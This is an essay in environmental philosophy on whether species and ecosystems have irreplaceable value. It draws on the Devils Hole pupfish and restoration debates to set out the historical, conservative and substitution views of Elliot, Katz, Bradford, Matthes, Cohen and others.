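# Irreplaceability as a source of value in species and ecosystems

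## What it means to call a living thing irreplaceable

In environmental ethics and the theory of value, a species or ecosystem is irreplaceable if nothing that came after it could fully make up for its loss. Conservationists frequently appeal to this idea, often as if it settled the matter. Philosophers are more divided. Some think people have a reason to preserve an irreplaceable species beyond the amount of good it contains. Others think a good enough substitute would leave nothing to regret, and that a civilisation with better technology might be able to make one.

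The Devils Hole pupfish nearly became a test case for irreplaceability in 2025. The fish is about an inch long, and its only natural home is a flooded limestone cavern in the Nevada desert, where it feeds and breeds on a rock shelf of about 215 square feet. The National Park Service and its partners counted 191 of them in spring 2024. Then two earthquakes sent waves across the shelf that swept algae and eggs into the depths, and a dive in March 2025 found only about 20 fish, as Morales recounts in *Inside Devils Hole*. Since 2013, wildlife managers had bred a reserve population in a 100,000-gallon tank that copies parts of the shelf and the deep pool. They released 19 of these fish into the cavern, the first captive pupfish returned there. More releases followed, and the count was 77 in spring 2026.

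Suppose the wild fish had all died first, and the managers had then stocked the empty cavern from the tank. Part of what the new population lacked would have been biological. A geneticist interviewed for NPR's *As federal scientists faced turmoil, the Devils Hole pupfish reached a crisis point* (2026) pointed out that the tank fish had never faced the selective pressures of the cavern, and expected their release to cut the wild population's genetic diversity by about half. A better tank might close that gap. Would fish that matched the old ones gene for gene and grazed the same algae off the same shelf still lack anything?

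Whether pupfish can be replaced depends on why they are valued. They can live in water several times saltier than the sea, and Callicott (1995), in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, mentions the hope that their kidneys might help in treating renal disease. This would be instrumental value, the value of a means to an end, and anything else that helped doctors as much could replace the fish. The biologist Phil Pister devoted himself to saving desert fishes because he believed they had value for their own sake, whether or not anyone found a use for them.

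Many writers call this intrinsic value, but "final value" is the safer term, for a reason Grau gives in *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*. On the philosopher G. E. Moore's influential account, a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal make-up, so a perfect duplicate must have the same intrinsic value. Final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, can also depend on other facts, such as where the thing came from.

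Irreplaceability is different from final value, the value something has for its own sake. Pleasure has final value if anything does, but it can be replaced. Bradford (2024) observes in *Irreplaceable Value* that you can make up for skipping dessert today by eating one tomorrow. The ozone layer is valuable mostly for what it does, but it is irreplaceable because nothing else does the same job.

### Five ideas that run together

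"Unique", "rare", "irreversible", "non-fungible" and "irreplaceable" can look like near-synonyms in arguments for conservation. They come apart quickly under pressure.

Bradford's *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* counts an object as qualitatively unique when it differs in some respect from the other members of its kind and those others resemble each other. By this definition, no snowflake is unique, because every snowflake differs from every other. A toothbrush that leaves the factory curled like a corkscrew is unique, but that gives nobody a reason to preserve it in a museum. Rarity is much like uniqueness, but applies to a few objects instead of one. Gunn's *Why Should We Care about Rare Species?* (1980) analyses how rarity relates to value and concludes by resting the case for rare species on the intrinsic value of each species' existence. If that is right, rarity explains why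 saving a species is urgent but not why it is worth doing.

Irreversibility is a property of events. Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, so the term needs a narrower meaning to be useful. It may refer to the value of keeping options open, or to losses that differ in quality from other losses. Manson (2007) separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses. None of these is the same as irreplaceability, since burning a banknote is irreversible but another banknote can replace it.

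Banknotes are the standard example of fungible things, which can be exchanged without loss for something else of equal value. A non-fungible thing can't be exchanged this way, but it may still be replaceable. Grau's example is Jimi Hendrix's guitars. An admirer might refuse to trade one for any other guitar, whatever its price, yet happily accept another of Hendrix's in its place. The pupfish could likewise be replaceable by other pupfish but not by any number of trout.

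Matthes (2013), in *History, Value, and Irreplaceability*, calls an object meaningfully irreplaceable if no substitute would be valuable in the same way. He includes "meaningfully" because every object has its own particular history, but that alone doesn't stop another object from replacing it. Someone whose umbrella is stolen, for example, just wants another umbrella. Matthes adds that destroying a replaceable object can still be a serious loss. It may be very bad to burn one of two Warhol prints that are valuable in the same way, even though either could replace the other. He also notes that an irreplaceable painting is not beyond price, since its owner may still have good reason to sell it.

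### Irreplaceable to whom

Bradford distinguishes personal from impersonal irreplaceable value. A drawing by your four-year-old daughter may have personal irreplaceable value for you. Value of this kind gives reasons only to the person who has the attachment. Other people may have reason to be careful with the drawing, but for your sake rather than the drawing's. A Shakespeare folio has impersonal irreplaceable value, which gives everyone reason to look after it.

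The clearest personal cases involve love. Grau discusses the wealthy owners of a dog named Missy, who backed a $2.3 million project to clone her while admitting that the clone would not be Missy. Critics called the owners sentimental, but Grau thinks they were not sentimental enough, since someone who can transfer their love to a duplicate seems to have loved the dog's coat and temperament rather than the dog. He then imagines that a close friend moves permanently to another planet and an exact physical and psychological copy takes over her job and her place in your life. Most people would feel that they had lost something, because the copy has all of the friend's qualities but not the history they shared with her.

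Bradford has suggested that personal and impersonal irreplaceable value might differ only in amount. Villalba Cuesta argues in *Why The Rose Matters* that they differ in kind. Her example is the Little Prince's rose, which looks like five thousand others but is irreplaceable for him because he needs it to feel secure. This makes the rose good for the prince, but it gives strangers no reason to cherish it.

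The disagreement affects which wild species count as irreplaceable. One of the biologists who released the tank fish remembers peering into Devils Hole as a child, on a trip with his mother, and he would have felt a personal loss if the pupfish had died out. If a species is irreplaceable only because many people have attachments like his, then an obscure beetle that nobody has ever encountered is not irreplaceable. Defenders of species usually want to claim more than that, so they need the impersonal kind of irreplaceability.

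### Martin's argument

Even impersonal irreplaceability is not obviously a reason to keep something. John Martin (1979), in *The Concept of the Irreplaceable*, began with the argument as it often comes up in environmental debates:

- X is irreplaceable.
- So X ought to be preserved.

Martin, a logician, thought that people were right to find this persuasive about the temple of Abu Simbel, which the Aswan Dam would have drowned, and about the scenery of the national parks. But the same two lines would have protected smallpox. Nothing else was smallpox, and getting rid of it was a great good. He suspected that most people would feel the same about mosquitoes. As it stands, then, the argument is invalid, and he went looking for the missing step. His repair, lightly reworded, runs:

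1. Necessarily, X is the only member of some kind K.
2. Something of kind K ought to exist.
3. So X ought to exist.

To show that this version is valid, Martin borrowed a utilitarian reading of "ought". Something ought to be the case if, for every way the world could go next without it, there is a better way the world could go next with it. By line 1, only X can be a K, so any possible next state of the world without X has no Ks. By line 2, there is a better possible next state that contains a K, and by line 1 that K must be X. Every possible next state without X is therefore worse than some possible next state with X, so X ought to exist.

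Smallpox is irreplaceable, but it doesn't belong to any kind that the world is better for having. All the goodness of an irreplaceable living thing comes from belonging to such a kind. Irreplaceability only guarantees that nothing else can supply that goodness.

The repaired argument also depends heavily on the choice of K. If K is "fish that can graze the shelf in Devils Hole", anyone who cares about desert pools will probably grant that there ought to be some, but the tank fish qualify, so line 1 fails. If K is "fish whose ancestors never left Devils Hole", line 1 looks safe, but a sceptic can fairly ask why there ought to be any such fish. Martin saw the same problem in economics. Economists sort things into broad kinds by their effects on human satisfaction, and the broader the kind, the harder it is to make a case for any one member.

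### What could come next

Martin uses "necessarily" in line 1 to mean only that nothing else is a K in any state that could come immediately after the present one, not that nothing else could be a K in any conceivable world. Irreplaceability is then relative to a time and to what people can do at that time. Rubber trees and natural diamonds, Martin notes, were once very important for their industrial properties and became less so when synthetics arrived, though the trees and stones themselves had not changed.

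The northern white rhinoceros may slowly be going the same way. Only two females remain, and neither is fit to carry a calf. Nautilus' *When a Species’ Survival Hinges on Every Single Embryo* (2026) reported 39 laboratory embryos, which scientists had made with eggs from one of the females and frozen sperm from dead males. Ol Pejeta Conservancy's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026) reported three transfers into southern white rhinoceros surrogates, none of which led to a lasting pregnancy. If a transfer succeeds, the two females will no longer be the only members of their kind, though they themselves will not have changed.

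Under Martin's definition, an alternative must be part of the next state of the world. This excludes a calf born in five years' time and a pupfish that somebody rebuilds from a stored genome in five hundred years. Someone could reasonably instead count as an alternative anything that a technologically mature civilisation could bring about, meaning one with nearly all the technical abilities that physics allows. Far fewer things would then be irreplaceable, at least where K depends on what a thing is like or what it does.

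### Blindness to the past

When K depends on how a thing came to be, better technology does not help replace it. Martin calls such properties "genetic", in the sense of "genesis" rather than DNA. His four groups of examples are works of art, keepsakes, persons and wonders of nature. A forgery is worth less than the original even if nobody can tell them apart by looking. A Yosemite Valley built in a year by bulldozers and landscape gardeners would not equal the one that natural forces made over eons.

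Utilitarianism handles most of the other cases well. It can explain why people should protect the ozone layer, or the cinchona tree as a source of quinine, and Martin points out that preservationists could often defeat their utilitarian opponents with utilitarian calculations. But he thinks it cannot, in principle, handle the cases that depend on history. Two worlds could be exactly alike now and at every later moment, even though nature carved a valley in one and bulldozers carved it in the other. A utilitarian judges what ought to exist by what comes afterwards, which is the same in both worlds, so the verdict must be the same too. Yet only one world contains a naturally formed valley. The utilitarian "ought" therefore cannot pick out that kind of thing, and line 2 fails for every kind defined by its history.

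The proof is sound for the theory Martin describes, which ranks the world instant by instant. It does not apply to a consequentialist who ranks whole histories and holds that a history in which the old valley survives is better than one in which a copy replaces it. That position is coherent, but it is very different from the cost-benefit analysis Martin had in mind.

Utilitarians can also count the past indirectly, because people care where things came from and the utilitarian sum includes what people care about. Martin accepts much of this, and thinks it would be perfectly all right to dam Yosemite if nobody now or in the future cared about it. But he worries that the sum tends to come out wrong, because wilderness lovers are a small part of the public and are outweighed by people who want roads and motor boats. He also worries that a lie can satisfy people's attitudes as well as the truth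 can. He imagines going through your belongings, finding the first dollar you ever earned, and swapping it for a bill from his own wallet. The swap still seems wrong even though you would never know about it.

The first 19 tank fish put into Devils Hole are rather like that dollar. The managers were in a hurry and took no fin clips from them, so scientists cannot tell them from the wild fish, NPR reports. But nobody deceived anybody, and without the tank fish there may have been no fish at all.

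Martin's dollar example is less decisive than he makes it look. He says that the most plausible form of utility is the satisfaction of preferences, and you presumably want to keep the actual dollar, not just to believe that you have it. The switch frustrates that preference whether or not you find out. A utilitarian who counts preferences rather than feelings can therefore condemn the switch, though only by including facts about the past in the calculation. But this utilitarian cannot defend a valley about which nobody has any preference. In *Utilitarianism and Preservation*, Katz (1979) replied to Martin that a theory that measures goodness by human satisfaction justifies protecting natural objects only when protecting them suits people. Martin left open whether to reject utilitarianism as it stands or give up the intuitions about history, but he put the burden of proof on the utilitarian.

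Philosophers have offered four main views of what, if anything, makes a wild species irreplaceable. On the historical view, which Bradford has worked out most fully, a thing is irreplaceable when what makes it good depends on properties that no new object can come to have. Value conservatives hold that an existing valuable thing should sometimes be kept even though something more valuable could take its place. A third view emphasizes rarity and distinctness, so a species with few close relatives on the evolutionary tree counts for more than one with many. A fourth view accepts substitutes, and holds that if fish kept in a tank were good enough replacements for the wild ones, nobody would have anything to mourn.

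## The view that history makes the value

Around 1980, Australians were debating whether companies should mine the beach sands of Fraser Island. Doug Anthony, the deputy prime minister, suggested that mining could resume once the public knew more about how the companies reclaimed the land. A commission of inquiry disagreed. The commissioners thought mining would permanently destroy the impression of a wild, uncultivated refuge, even if the plants recovered on every mined site. In *Faking Nature*, Elliot (1982) looked for a principle that could justify this judgement and settled on the principle that an area's origin partly determines its value.

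### Elliot's dunes

Elliot imagines a company that wants to dig up an area of dunes for rutile, an ore of titanium. Everyone involved, including the company, agrees that the dunes have value apart from their uses. The company promises to rebuild them afterwards, so that any loss will be temporary. Elliot calls the assumption behind this promise the restoration thesis: creating something of equal value later makes up for destroying something valuable now. He grants the company almost everything it could want. The rebuilt dunes are so good that even a close inspection would not reveal the mining. (They can't be quite perfect, he admits in a footnote, because the company is not going to put the minerals back.)

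If the dunes were valuable only for what they contain, such as a variety of plants, an endangered animal or some striking landforms, it wouldn't matter how those things got there, and the restoration thesis would be true. To resist it, a conservationist has to find something valuable about the dunes that no rebuilding could bring back. Elliot proposes naturalness, meaning roughly that people have not modified the area. Naturalness comes in degrees, and Elliot thinks it counts in a landscape's favour, though it doesn't make everything natural good. Disease is natural, and turning a barren landscape into a richer one may be an improvement.

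Elliot thinks an engineer would beg the question by answering, as one might, that two areas exactly alike must be equally valuable, since this assumes that an area's past can't affect its value. He gives three cases in which the past seems to matter. In the first, the council wants to lay sewer pipes where a fragile sculpture stands in your garden, and offers you an exact copy. In the second, someone gives you what seems to be a Vermeer for your birthday, then admits that it is a perfect replica of one that no longer exists. In the third, you treasure a delicate carving until you learn that the carver used the bone of a person killed for the purpose. You would think the copies less good than the originals, and you would no longer value the carving as you did, even though you can see no difference in the objects.

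These cases are less alike than they look. A murder spoils the carving, and the replica lacks Vermeer's achievement, but the original dunes had no maker, so rebuilding them can't lose value in either of these ways. Elliot saw part of the problem. He accepted that judging a painting involves judging what the painter intended, and that nature is not a work of art. But he thought that judgements of nature also depend on knowing what one is looking at. He had long admired a stand of mountain ash for its tall, straight, evenly spaced trees, but he valued it less after he found out that people had planted it to replace a forest that had burnt down.

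Turner (2018), in *History and Value*, gives a stranger example that probably helps Elliot more. In 2014 an auction house sold a 40-inch coprolite (fossilised dung) for more than $10,000. It was probably never dung. On one hypothesis, such objects formed when silt and clay squeezed into hollow wood. The auctioneers had praised its "immense length", which would be remarkable for a coprolite but not for a lump of silt. The case involves no artist or crime, yet the object's origin still changes what there is to admire in it.

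Elliot also separates the value of wild land from the value of experiencing it. He imagines a wilderness lover called John, whose captor wires him to a machine that simulates a spectacular hike. In a second version, John walks through a plastic forest that he thinks is real. In a third, the forest is real, but people replanted it over an old strip mine. The third forest is far better than the second, but Elliot thinks John gets less than he wants in all three cases, even if he never finds out. He adds that John could reasonably think a forest second best even if it had grown back by itself, because the mining would still have broken its continuity with the original forest.

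Gunn defended a version of the restoration thesis, arguing that people could in principle restore the full value of a damaged area, provided its distinctive species survived. Elliot (1994) replied that the restored area would still lack the relational property of having evolved naturally. By 1997 he described this property as one that adds to or intensifies the value of other things. He thought that if two islands were equally complex, but one had evolved that way and people had designed the other, the complexity of the first was worth much more. As Scoville (2013) points out in *Historical Environmental Values*, Elliot did allow that a restored site might match the original's value by gaining some very valuable new feature.

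### Two objections to the forgery analogy

Losin (1986), in *"Faking Nature": A Review*, objected that forgers deceive people and restorers do not. Losin thought Elliot would have had no case if he had called the rebuilt dunes a facsimile instead of a fake. But Elliot's argument doesn't depend on deception, since the council in his story is open about replacing the sculpture. O'Neill, Holland and Light (2008), in *Environmental Values*, observe that Elliot's reasoning works just as well for a replica as for a fake.

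Losin made a stronger objection by suggesting a different analogy, the restoration of the Sistine Chapel ceiling, which leaves Michelangelo's painting in place. Which analogy fits better depends on the project. Pulling invasive weeds out of a prairie is like cleaning the ceiling, while building a dune from bare sand is more like painting a new one. Elliot later drew a similar distinction between faking and restoring. His argument therefore applies to replacement, which much restoration work does not involve.

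Losin also objects that something isn't valuable just because people value it. If I see my desk, it follows that the desk is visible, but if I desire something, it doesn't follow that it is desirable. Similarly, many people's preference for untouched land doesn't show that such land is worth more. Elliot can reply that part of his aim was only to show that conservationists who turn down a perfect restoration are not being silly or irrational, and a coherent preference may be enough for that. A mining company could accept this and still ask why it should give up the rutile.

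The best answer in Elliot's paper is that wild forests and rivers represent a world outside human control. Scoville thinks one of the deep intuitions behind the view is similar, that it is desirable to live in a world where not everything reflects human purposes. This gives a reason to value natural origins, beyond the fact that people do value them. But it is mainly a reason to keep plenty of wild land. A company could respect it by mining one set of dunes and leaving similar ones alone.

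### Katz on restored nature as an artefact

Elliot thinks the rebuilt dunes would still have considerable value, though less than the originals, whereas Eric Katz thinks they would not be nature at all. Katz (1993) argues that artefacts have functions, because people make them for a purpose, and that natural things have none. People judge artefacts by their usefulness, but they can appreciate natural things for existing independently. Katz thinks human action turns natural things into artefacts, so he would limit even interventions intended as improvements. In *The Big Lie* (1992) he compares restoration to putting furniture over a stain in the carpet, and says it fulfils a dream of dominating nature. Critics often group the two philosophers together, but Elliot regards his own view as distinct from Katz's and even in conflict with it, as Light notes in *"Faking Nature" Revisited*.

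Katz's position is much harder to defend. If intervention turns natural things into artefacts, the managers who released tank fish into Devils Hole to rescue the wild population destroyed it. Hettinger raises the same difficulty more generally in notes on *The Big Lie*. Katz can support cleaning up a damaged ecosystem for people's benefit, but it is hard to see how he could support it for nature's own sake. Elliot avoids this problem with the pupfish because he can say that the release made the cavern slightly less natural but was well worth it.

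The charge of domination also requires something that can be dominated. O'Neill and colleagues point out that autonomy is important for people because it matters to them when someone thwarts their plans. Felling a stand of trees may matter, but it is doubtful that it matters to the stand. Ascribing autonomy also requires individuals that one can identify and follow over time. Apart from individual animals, nature contains few of these, unless one accepts something like the ecologist Frederic Clements's contentious theory that a plant community is a kind of organism. King (2019), in *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration*, thinks restorers can collaborate with other species instead of imposing on them. Katz defends his view against its critics in *Further adventures in the case against restoration* (2012) and maintains that any substantive environmentalism needs the ideas about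 nature that this debate brings out.

### Histories with people in them

O'Neill and colleagues agree with Elliot that history matters, but disagree about which history. Elliot says that a national park, unlike a restored mine, keeps its "causal continuity with the past". But bulldozers and diggers are causes too, and they connect the old dunes to the new ones as firmly as wind and tide would have. Elliot must mean a particular kind of continuity, one that excludes human causes.

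Yosemite is an awkward case for this view. Holland and O'Neill (1996), in *The Integrity of Nature Over Time*, cite the diaries of gold-seekers who crossed the Sierra Nevada in 1849 and found huge, widely spaced trees in a grassy parkland full of flowers. Native Americans had maintained this landscape with fire, partly to create pasture for game, but later managers treated it as primitive America. After a military expedition drove the Ahwahneechee out of Yosemite in 1851, the burning stopped and brush replaced much of the meadow. In the giant sequoia groves, litter built up on the forest floor and made it harder for new sequoias to grow. Managers eventually began cutting and burning to restore the "primitive" landscape. Davis (2024) distinguishes valuing naturalness as fidelity to the past from valuing it as non-intervention, and argues that the two have radically different implications.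 Managers at Yosemite can't follow both, because fidelity to the past requires burning brush that non-intervention would leave alone.

O'Neill and colleagues agree with Elliot that a visitor who loved Yosemite as untouched wilderness has made a mistake, but they don't think the visitor has to value the place less overall. Someone who knows the valley's real history may come to value it for what people and natural processes made together, and feel sadness or shame at the absence of those who lived there. Turner likewise denies that human involvement always lowers a landscape's value. A forest with deer, foxes and turkeys has grown over an old granite quarry behind his house in Connecticut, and he finds it more beautiful because he knows what the hill used to be.

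Holland and O'Neill suggest that conservationists should ask how best to continue the story of a place. Ships once came to Reposaari, on the coast of Finland, to collect timber, and dumped ballast soil from southern Europe. Seeds in the soil grew into a flora that is unique to the area. Somebody who cared only about natural origins might want to pull these plants up, but Holland and O'Neill think that would be quite wrong. A natural origin is also not always enough to make something natural. They imagine people freezing naturally conceived panda embryos and releasing the resulting pandas into a bamboo forest 500 years later. Despite their origin, these pandas probably wouldn't count as natural, because of what happened in between.

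Their most general suggestion is that "nature" works like a proper name. It refers to this natural world, with its particular past, and not to anything that fits a description of naturalness. This would explain why a substitute could match every description of a lost forest and still not be what people cared about. On this view, we also don't have to admire every possible natural world, some of which might be horrific.

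But appeals to a place's story can justify too much. Scoville points out that defenders of industrial farming could tell a compelling story about human ingenuity and argue that it should continue. He thinks some ecological standard must limit which stories count. Many places also have several conflicting stories. Holland and O'Neill accept this, but reply that their approach reveals these conflicts rather than creating them. That seems fair, though it leaves a manager with little guidance about which story to continue.

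### Bradford's account of irreplaceable value

Bradford offers a more exact theory of what makes some of this value irreplaceable. She imagines a demon who destroys the Sistine Chapel. The greatest living architects and artists then build a new chapel so good that the total value of the world's art is higher than before. Most people would still think there was something to be sad about. Bradford assumes they are right and tries to describe the kind of value the world has lost.

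New objects can have most properties, such as being red or fuzzy, but there will never be another ceiling painted by Michelangelo. Bradford calls properties like this unreinstantiable. More than one object can have such a property. About 650 Stradivarius violins still exist, for example, but no more can be made.

Every object has its own history, so even an ordinary coin has unreinstantiable properties. These properties matter here only if they help explain why the object is good. Bradford calls the properties that make a thing valuable its good-making properties. She first proposes that a thing's value is irreplaceable when its good-making properties are unreinstantiable.

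This proposal leads to what she calls rampant pluralism. The basic goods would have to include being painted by Michelangelo, having belonged to Fred Astaire, being a piece of the Titanic, and millions of other things. No tidy theory of value could explain such a list. Bradford therefore adds a layer, which she calls a nested grounding structure:

- An object has an unreinstantiable property, such as having been made in the seventeenth century.
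- Because of this, it has a good-making property, such as being antique.
- Because it is antique, it has value, and this value is irreplaceable.

On this view, the list of basic goods can be fairly short, because a thimble, a sword and a chair can all be valuable for being antique.

A second objection is that irreplaceable value might be everywhere. Bradford imagines a man called Nathan enjoying a sunset whose exact combination of colours and cloud shapes may never recur. She replies that each colour and shape can recur, and that an unrepeated combination of repeatable properties is not enough for irreplaceable value. But the clouds also contain specks of dirt that contribute to the colours, and each speck has its own past. So the sunset's beauty depends slightly on unreinstantiable properties, and the value of everything else good probably does too.

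Bradford answers that these properties must be central to explaining what makes the thing good. Different specks of dirt would have given Nathan much the same sunset, so the history of the specks is peripheral. She contrasts this with the patina on an early nineteenth-century chair. Patina is also partly dirt, but if the dirt had built up only in this century, the patina would be fake. Bradford does not say exactly how central a property has to be. She also accepts that irreplaceable value may be more common than people suppose. If Nathan is watching the sunset with a dying friend on their last evening together, the friend's company is central to what makes the experience good.

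Irreplaceable value gives people different reasons from ordinary value. The usual response to something good is to promote it, which means bringing about more of it. If that were the only reason to care about the Sistine Chapel, people would have reason to demolish it whenever doing so would increase the total amount of good. Bradford thinks that irreplaceable value gives reasons to preserve, respect and cherish the object itself, though other goods can outweigh these reasons. She leaves a full explanation for later work, but part of it is that nobody can produce more of the thing, so preserving it is the only way to promote it. This can be true of an object that isn't one of a kind.

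The nested structure has a drawback, however. Bradford says that anything can become antique if one waits long enough. Likewise, a forest planted this year could be ancient in 3,000 years. If being ancient is what makes a forest good, then the new forest will eventually be good in the same way, and felling the old one only interrupts that good for a very long time. A defender could choose a narrower good-making property, such as being a surviving piece of the last ice age. But the narrower these properties get, the more of them there have to be, and the long list of basic goods starts to return.

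Elliot's view has a similar weakness, because having evolved naturally is not an unreinstantiable property. According to Holland and O'Neill, Finland gains about 1,000 square kilometres of new land every century as its coast rises from the sea, and wild dunes could form there without human help. If Elliot is right, a mining company can't restore everything it destroys, but natural processes might eventually replace it. His remark about the forest that grows back by itself suggests that he also wanted continuity with the particular forest that stood there before, which is a stronger requirement. That continuity is unreinstantiable, but he spends most of the paper defending the value of natural origin instead.

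### What matters in the past of a forest or a fish

Bradford lists the Giant Sequoia Forest among irreplaceable things but doesn't say which parts of its history make it irreplaceable. She tests how central a property is by asking how much difference it makes to whatever makes the forest good.

If a sequoia grove is valuable because it is ancient, it matters that the trees sprouted long ago, but it matters little which squirrel dropped which cone. If the grove is valuable as a record of the past, more details of its history matter. Old sequoias, for example, have scars from fires in particular years. Someone could carve the same marks into a young tree, but they would be fake because no fire made them.

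If the grove is good because people did not shape it, the use of fire by Native Americans is central too, and counts against the grove's value. O'Neill and colleagues would treat the burning as central, but as part of what makes the place worth caring about. Bradford's test can't settle this disagreement, because it only works once someone has decided what makes the forest good. She acknowledges that she doesn't defend any particular list of good-making properties.

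One plausible source of the Devils Hole pupfish's value is that it is the living product of a long separate evolution. This depends mainly on unbroken descent from the fish that first colonised the cavern, and hardly at all on which fish spawned on which part of the shelf in a given spring. The tank fish descend from the same ancestors, and a few generations in a tank make little difference to a long evolutionary history. By this test they have most of what made the wild fish valuable. Holland and O'Neill might credit them with less, since the frozen pandas in their example also have flawless ancestry.

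The good-making property here must include being alive as well as being a product of evolution, because a dead pupfish in a jar of alcohol has the same ancestors as a live one. If ancestry were all that mattered, a museum could preserve the species' irreplaceable value by keeping dead specimens. Bradford's theory can avoid this result because it allows good-making properties to depend on a mixture of repeatable and unrepeatable ones. For instance, an old object in good condition has more irreplaceable value than a battered one, although new objects can be in good condition too. Similarly, the value of the species could depend both on being alive, which is repeatable, and on being descended from the first cavern fish, which is not.

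### Matthes's doubts about history

Matthes agrees that people are right to value things for their histories, but he thinks irreplaceability has little to do with it. An object isn't irreplaceable merely because it has its own past, as his example of the stolen umbrella showed. A historical fact matters only if it bears on some way of being valuable. Not being a Vermeer counts against a painting by the forger Han van Meegeren only if one is judging it as a Vermeer. Bradford can accept all this, since her requirement of centrality has much the same effect.

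Matthes also argues that things can have historical value and still be replaceable. One of Hendrix's guitars, for example, may be replaceable by another. He imagines a world where objects divide like cells, so that your grandfather's ring becomes two rings with exactly the same past. Either could replace the other, but you would still value them for their history, however many there were. A thing can also be irreplaceable without being valued for its history. If only one umbrella were left and nobody could make another, it would be irreplaceable, but people would still value it for keeping off the rain.

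Matthes and Bradford disagree partly because they use "irreplaceable" differently. Matthes asks whether any other object could be valuable in the same way, while Bradford asks only whether a new one could. One Stradivarius might therefore be replaceable by another in Matthes's sense, even though the value of both is irreplaceable in Bradford's.

The two definitions are closer when a whole species is at stake. Matthes suggests that evolutionary history may give all members of a species the same kind of value, because they share it. One pupfish can then take the place of another, but if they all die, no living fish has that history. Less of the history may be lost if a close relative survives, because two species that separated recently have most of their ancestry in common. Matthes thinks this might justify saving one species from a long, isolated lineage instead of several species closely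 related to each other.

Matthes also explains better than Elliot why anyone should care about origins. People can't travel to the past, but they can have contact with objects that come from it, such as the desk where Jefferson drafted the Declaration of Independence in 1776. Matthes compares this to holding a moon rock after everyone has forgotten how to reach the moon. He thinks the great redwood forests can also give people this kind of contact with the past.

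This explains why an old forest matters to those who walk through it, but it explains less well why a beetle that nobody will ever encounter matters. It also gives no obvious reason to prefer living things to fossils, many of which are much older. Holland and O'Neill offer more of a reason, because they care about how a story continues as well as how it began. Only living members of a species can continue its history, although a fossil can also put someone in touch with it.

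## The view that existing things should be kept even when something better could replace them

Bradford's theory protects things whose past no new object can share. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, best known as a socialist, defended value conservatism, a bias towards keeping what already exists. This bias would protect new things too, and it has little to do with party politics. One of his favourite examples was All Souls, his Oxford college. He thought it could reasonably keep some of its insular traditions even if dropping them would bring it closer to the standards of a modern research university.

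### Cohen's case

Cohen's main argument depends on the difference between caring about value and caring about the things that have it. Suppose a museum could get a slightly better statue only by melting down a fine one for its bronze. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would do this without regret. Cohen thinks this person treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty, even though it was valuable for its own sake. It would be odd to say that you will cherish something until a better one comes along, though you can decide to value it on those terms.

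He calls this kind of value "particular value" and distinguishes it from "personal value", which a thing has because of its relation to someone. For example, he was fond of an old pencil eraser and didn't want a different one, even though it was no better than other erasers.

Cohen also thought that people must accept some things as given. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) reports that Cohen found an "attitude of universal mastery" repugnant and, at the extreme, insane. His objection is close to Katz's complaint about dominating nature, but it applies to much more than nature. One of Cohen's examples is a man who gradually replaces the parts of his body with artificial ones.

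Particular value doesn't depend on age or origin. If a mining company had finished rebuilding Elliot's dunes last week, Elliot would value them less than the originals because people made them. Cohen would still protect them from being replaced by something slightly better, just as he would protect any other dunes of equal value.

### A premium for existing

Bader (2013), in a review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that reprints Cohen's essay, treats the bias toward existing things as extra value that a thing has because it exists. Suppose a meadow is worth 10 and gets a premium of 3 for existing. A landowner could turn it into a wetland worth 12 or a woodland worth 14. The wetland's gain of 2 is less than the premium, so it doesn't justify replacing the meadow, but the woodland's gain of 4 does. Cohen admitted that conservatism is "an expensive taste", and in this example it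 could mean giving up as much as 3 units of value.

Bader shows that this leads to trouble if the landowner makes the wrong choice and digs the wetland:

| | Meadow | Wetland | Woodland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value without any premium | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Value while the meadow exists | 13 | 12 | 14 |
| Value once the wetland exists | 10 | 15 | 14 |

The landowner should have planted the woodland, but once the wetland exists it has a premium of its own, so the landowner should now keep it. The case for regret also changes once the wetland exists. Beforehand, digging it means losing 13 to gain 12, which is a mistake, but afterwards it means having lost 13 and gained 15, which looks like a success. Cohen could refuse to count a premium that depends on the choice someone is about to make. Bader replies that this might settle what to do beforehand, but it gives no reason to ignore the wetland's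 premium when looking back.

Keeping an existing thing when something better could replace it may be less strange than it sounds. Parents sometimes think they should have waited to have a child, and are still glad to have the child they had. They don't have to conclude that their decision was right after all, even though adding up the value seems to imply that it was.

How the premium is calculated also matters. Suppose people can save either one reef worth 100 or ten ponds worth 9 each. With a fixed premium of 3 for each thing, the reef counts for 103 and the ponds for 120. If the premium instead multiplies each thing's value by 1.2, the reef counts for 120 and the ponds for 108. Bader points out that Cohen never says what kind of function determines the premium. This is a large gap for conservation, since a fixed premium for each species would favour saving many minor species over a few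 outstanding ones.

Bader also asks whether bad things should get a penalty for existing if good things get a premium. A disease worth −10 would then count as −13, so replacing it with one worth −12 would seem like an improvement. Once the new disease existed, it would count as −15, and replacing it with one worth −14 would seem like another improvement. Cohen can avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, but he would have to explain why.

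Bader's most serious objection is that a premium doesn't achieve what Cohen wanted. Cohen objected to treating valuable things as containers of value, but giving a statue 3 extra units of value still treats it as a container. Bader thinks it would be more promising to say that existing things have a status people should respect.

O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that Cohen's own examples don't favour his view over ordinary theories of value, and offers a better test. It compares two histories of the universe that stretch endlessly into the past and future. In one, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when something destroys it. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Most theories of value can't explain an unselfish preference for the second history. Quigley grants that some people may have this preference,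 but doubts that it explains much of everyday conservatism. Cohen said that every sane person is conservative to some degree, and it doesn't seem insane to be indifferent between the two histories.

### Nebel's three versions

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) calls Cohen's position existential conservatism, the view that people have reason to preserve any existing thing with final value, even if something equally good or better could replace it. Nebel agrees that it is wrong to care about valuable things only for the sake of their value, but he doesn't think conservatism follows. Someone who loses one of Princess Diana's dresses while getting another that they value just as much might value both for their own sake and still have little to regret. Quigley repeats an example from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler that supports the same point. A painter might care about each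 new picture for itself, rather than about the total value of art, and still have no particular interest in preserving pictures.

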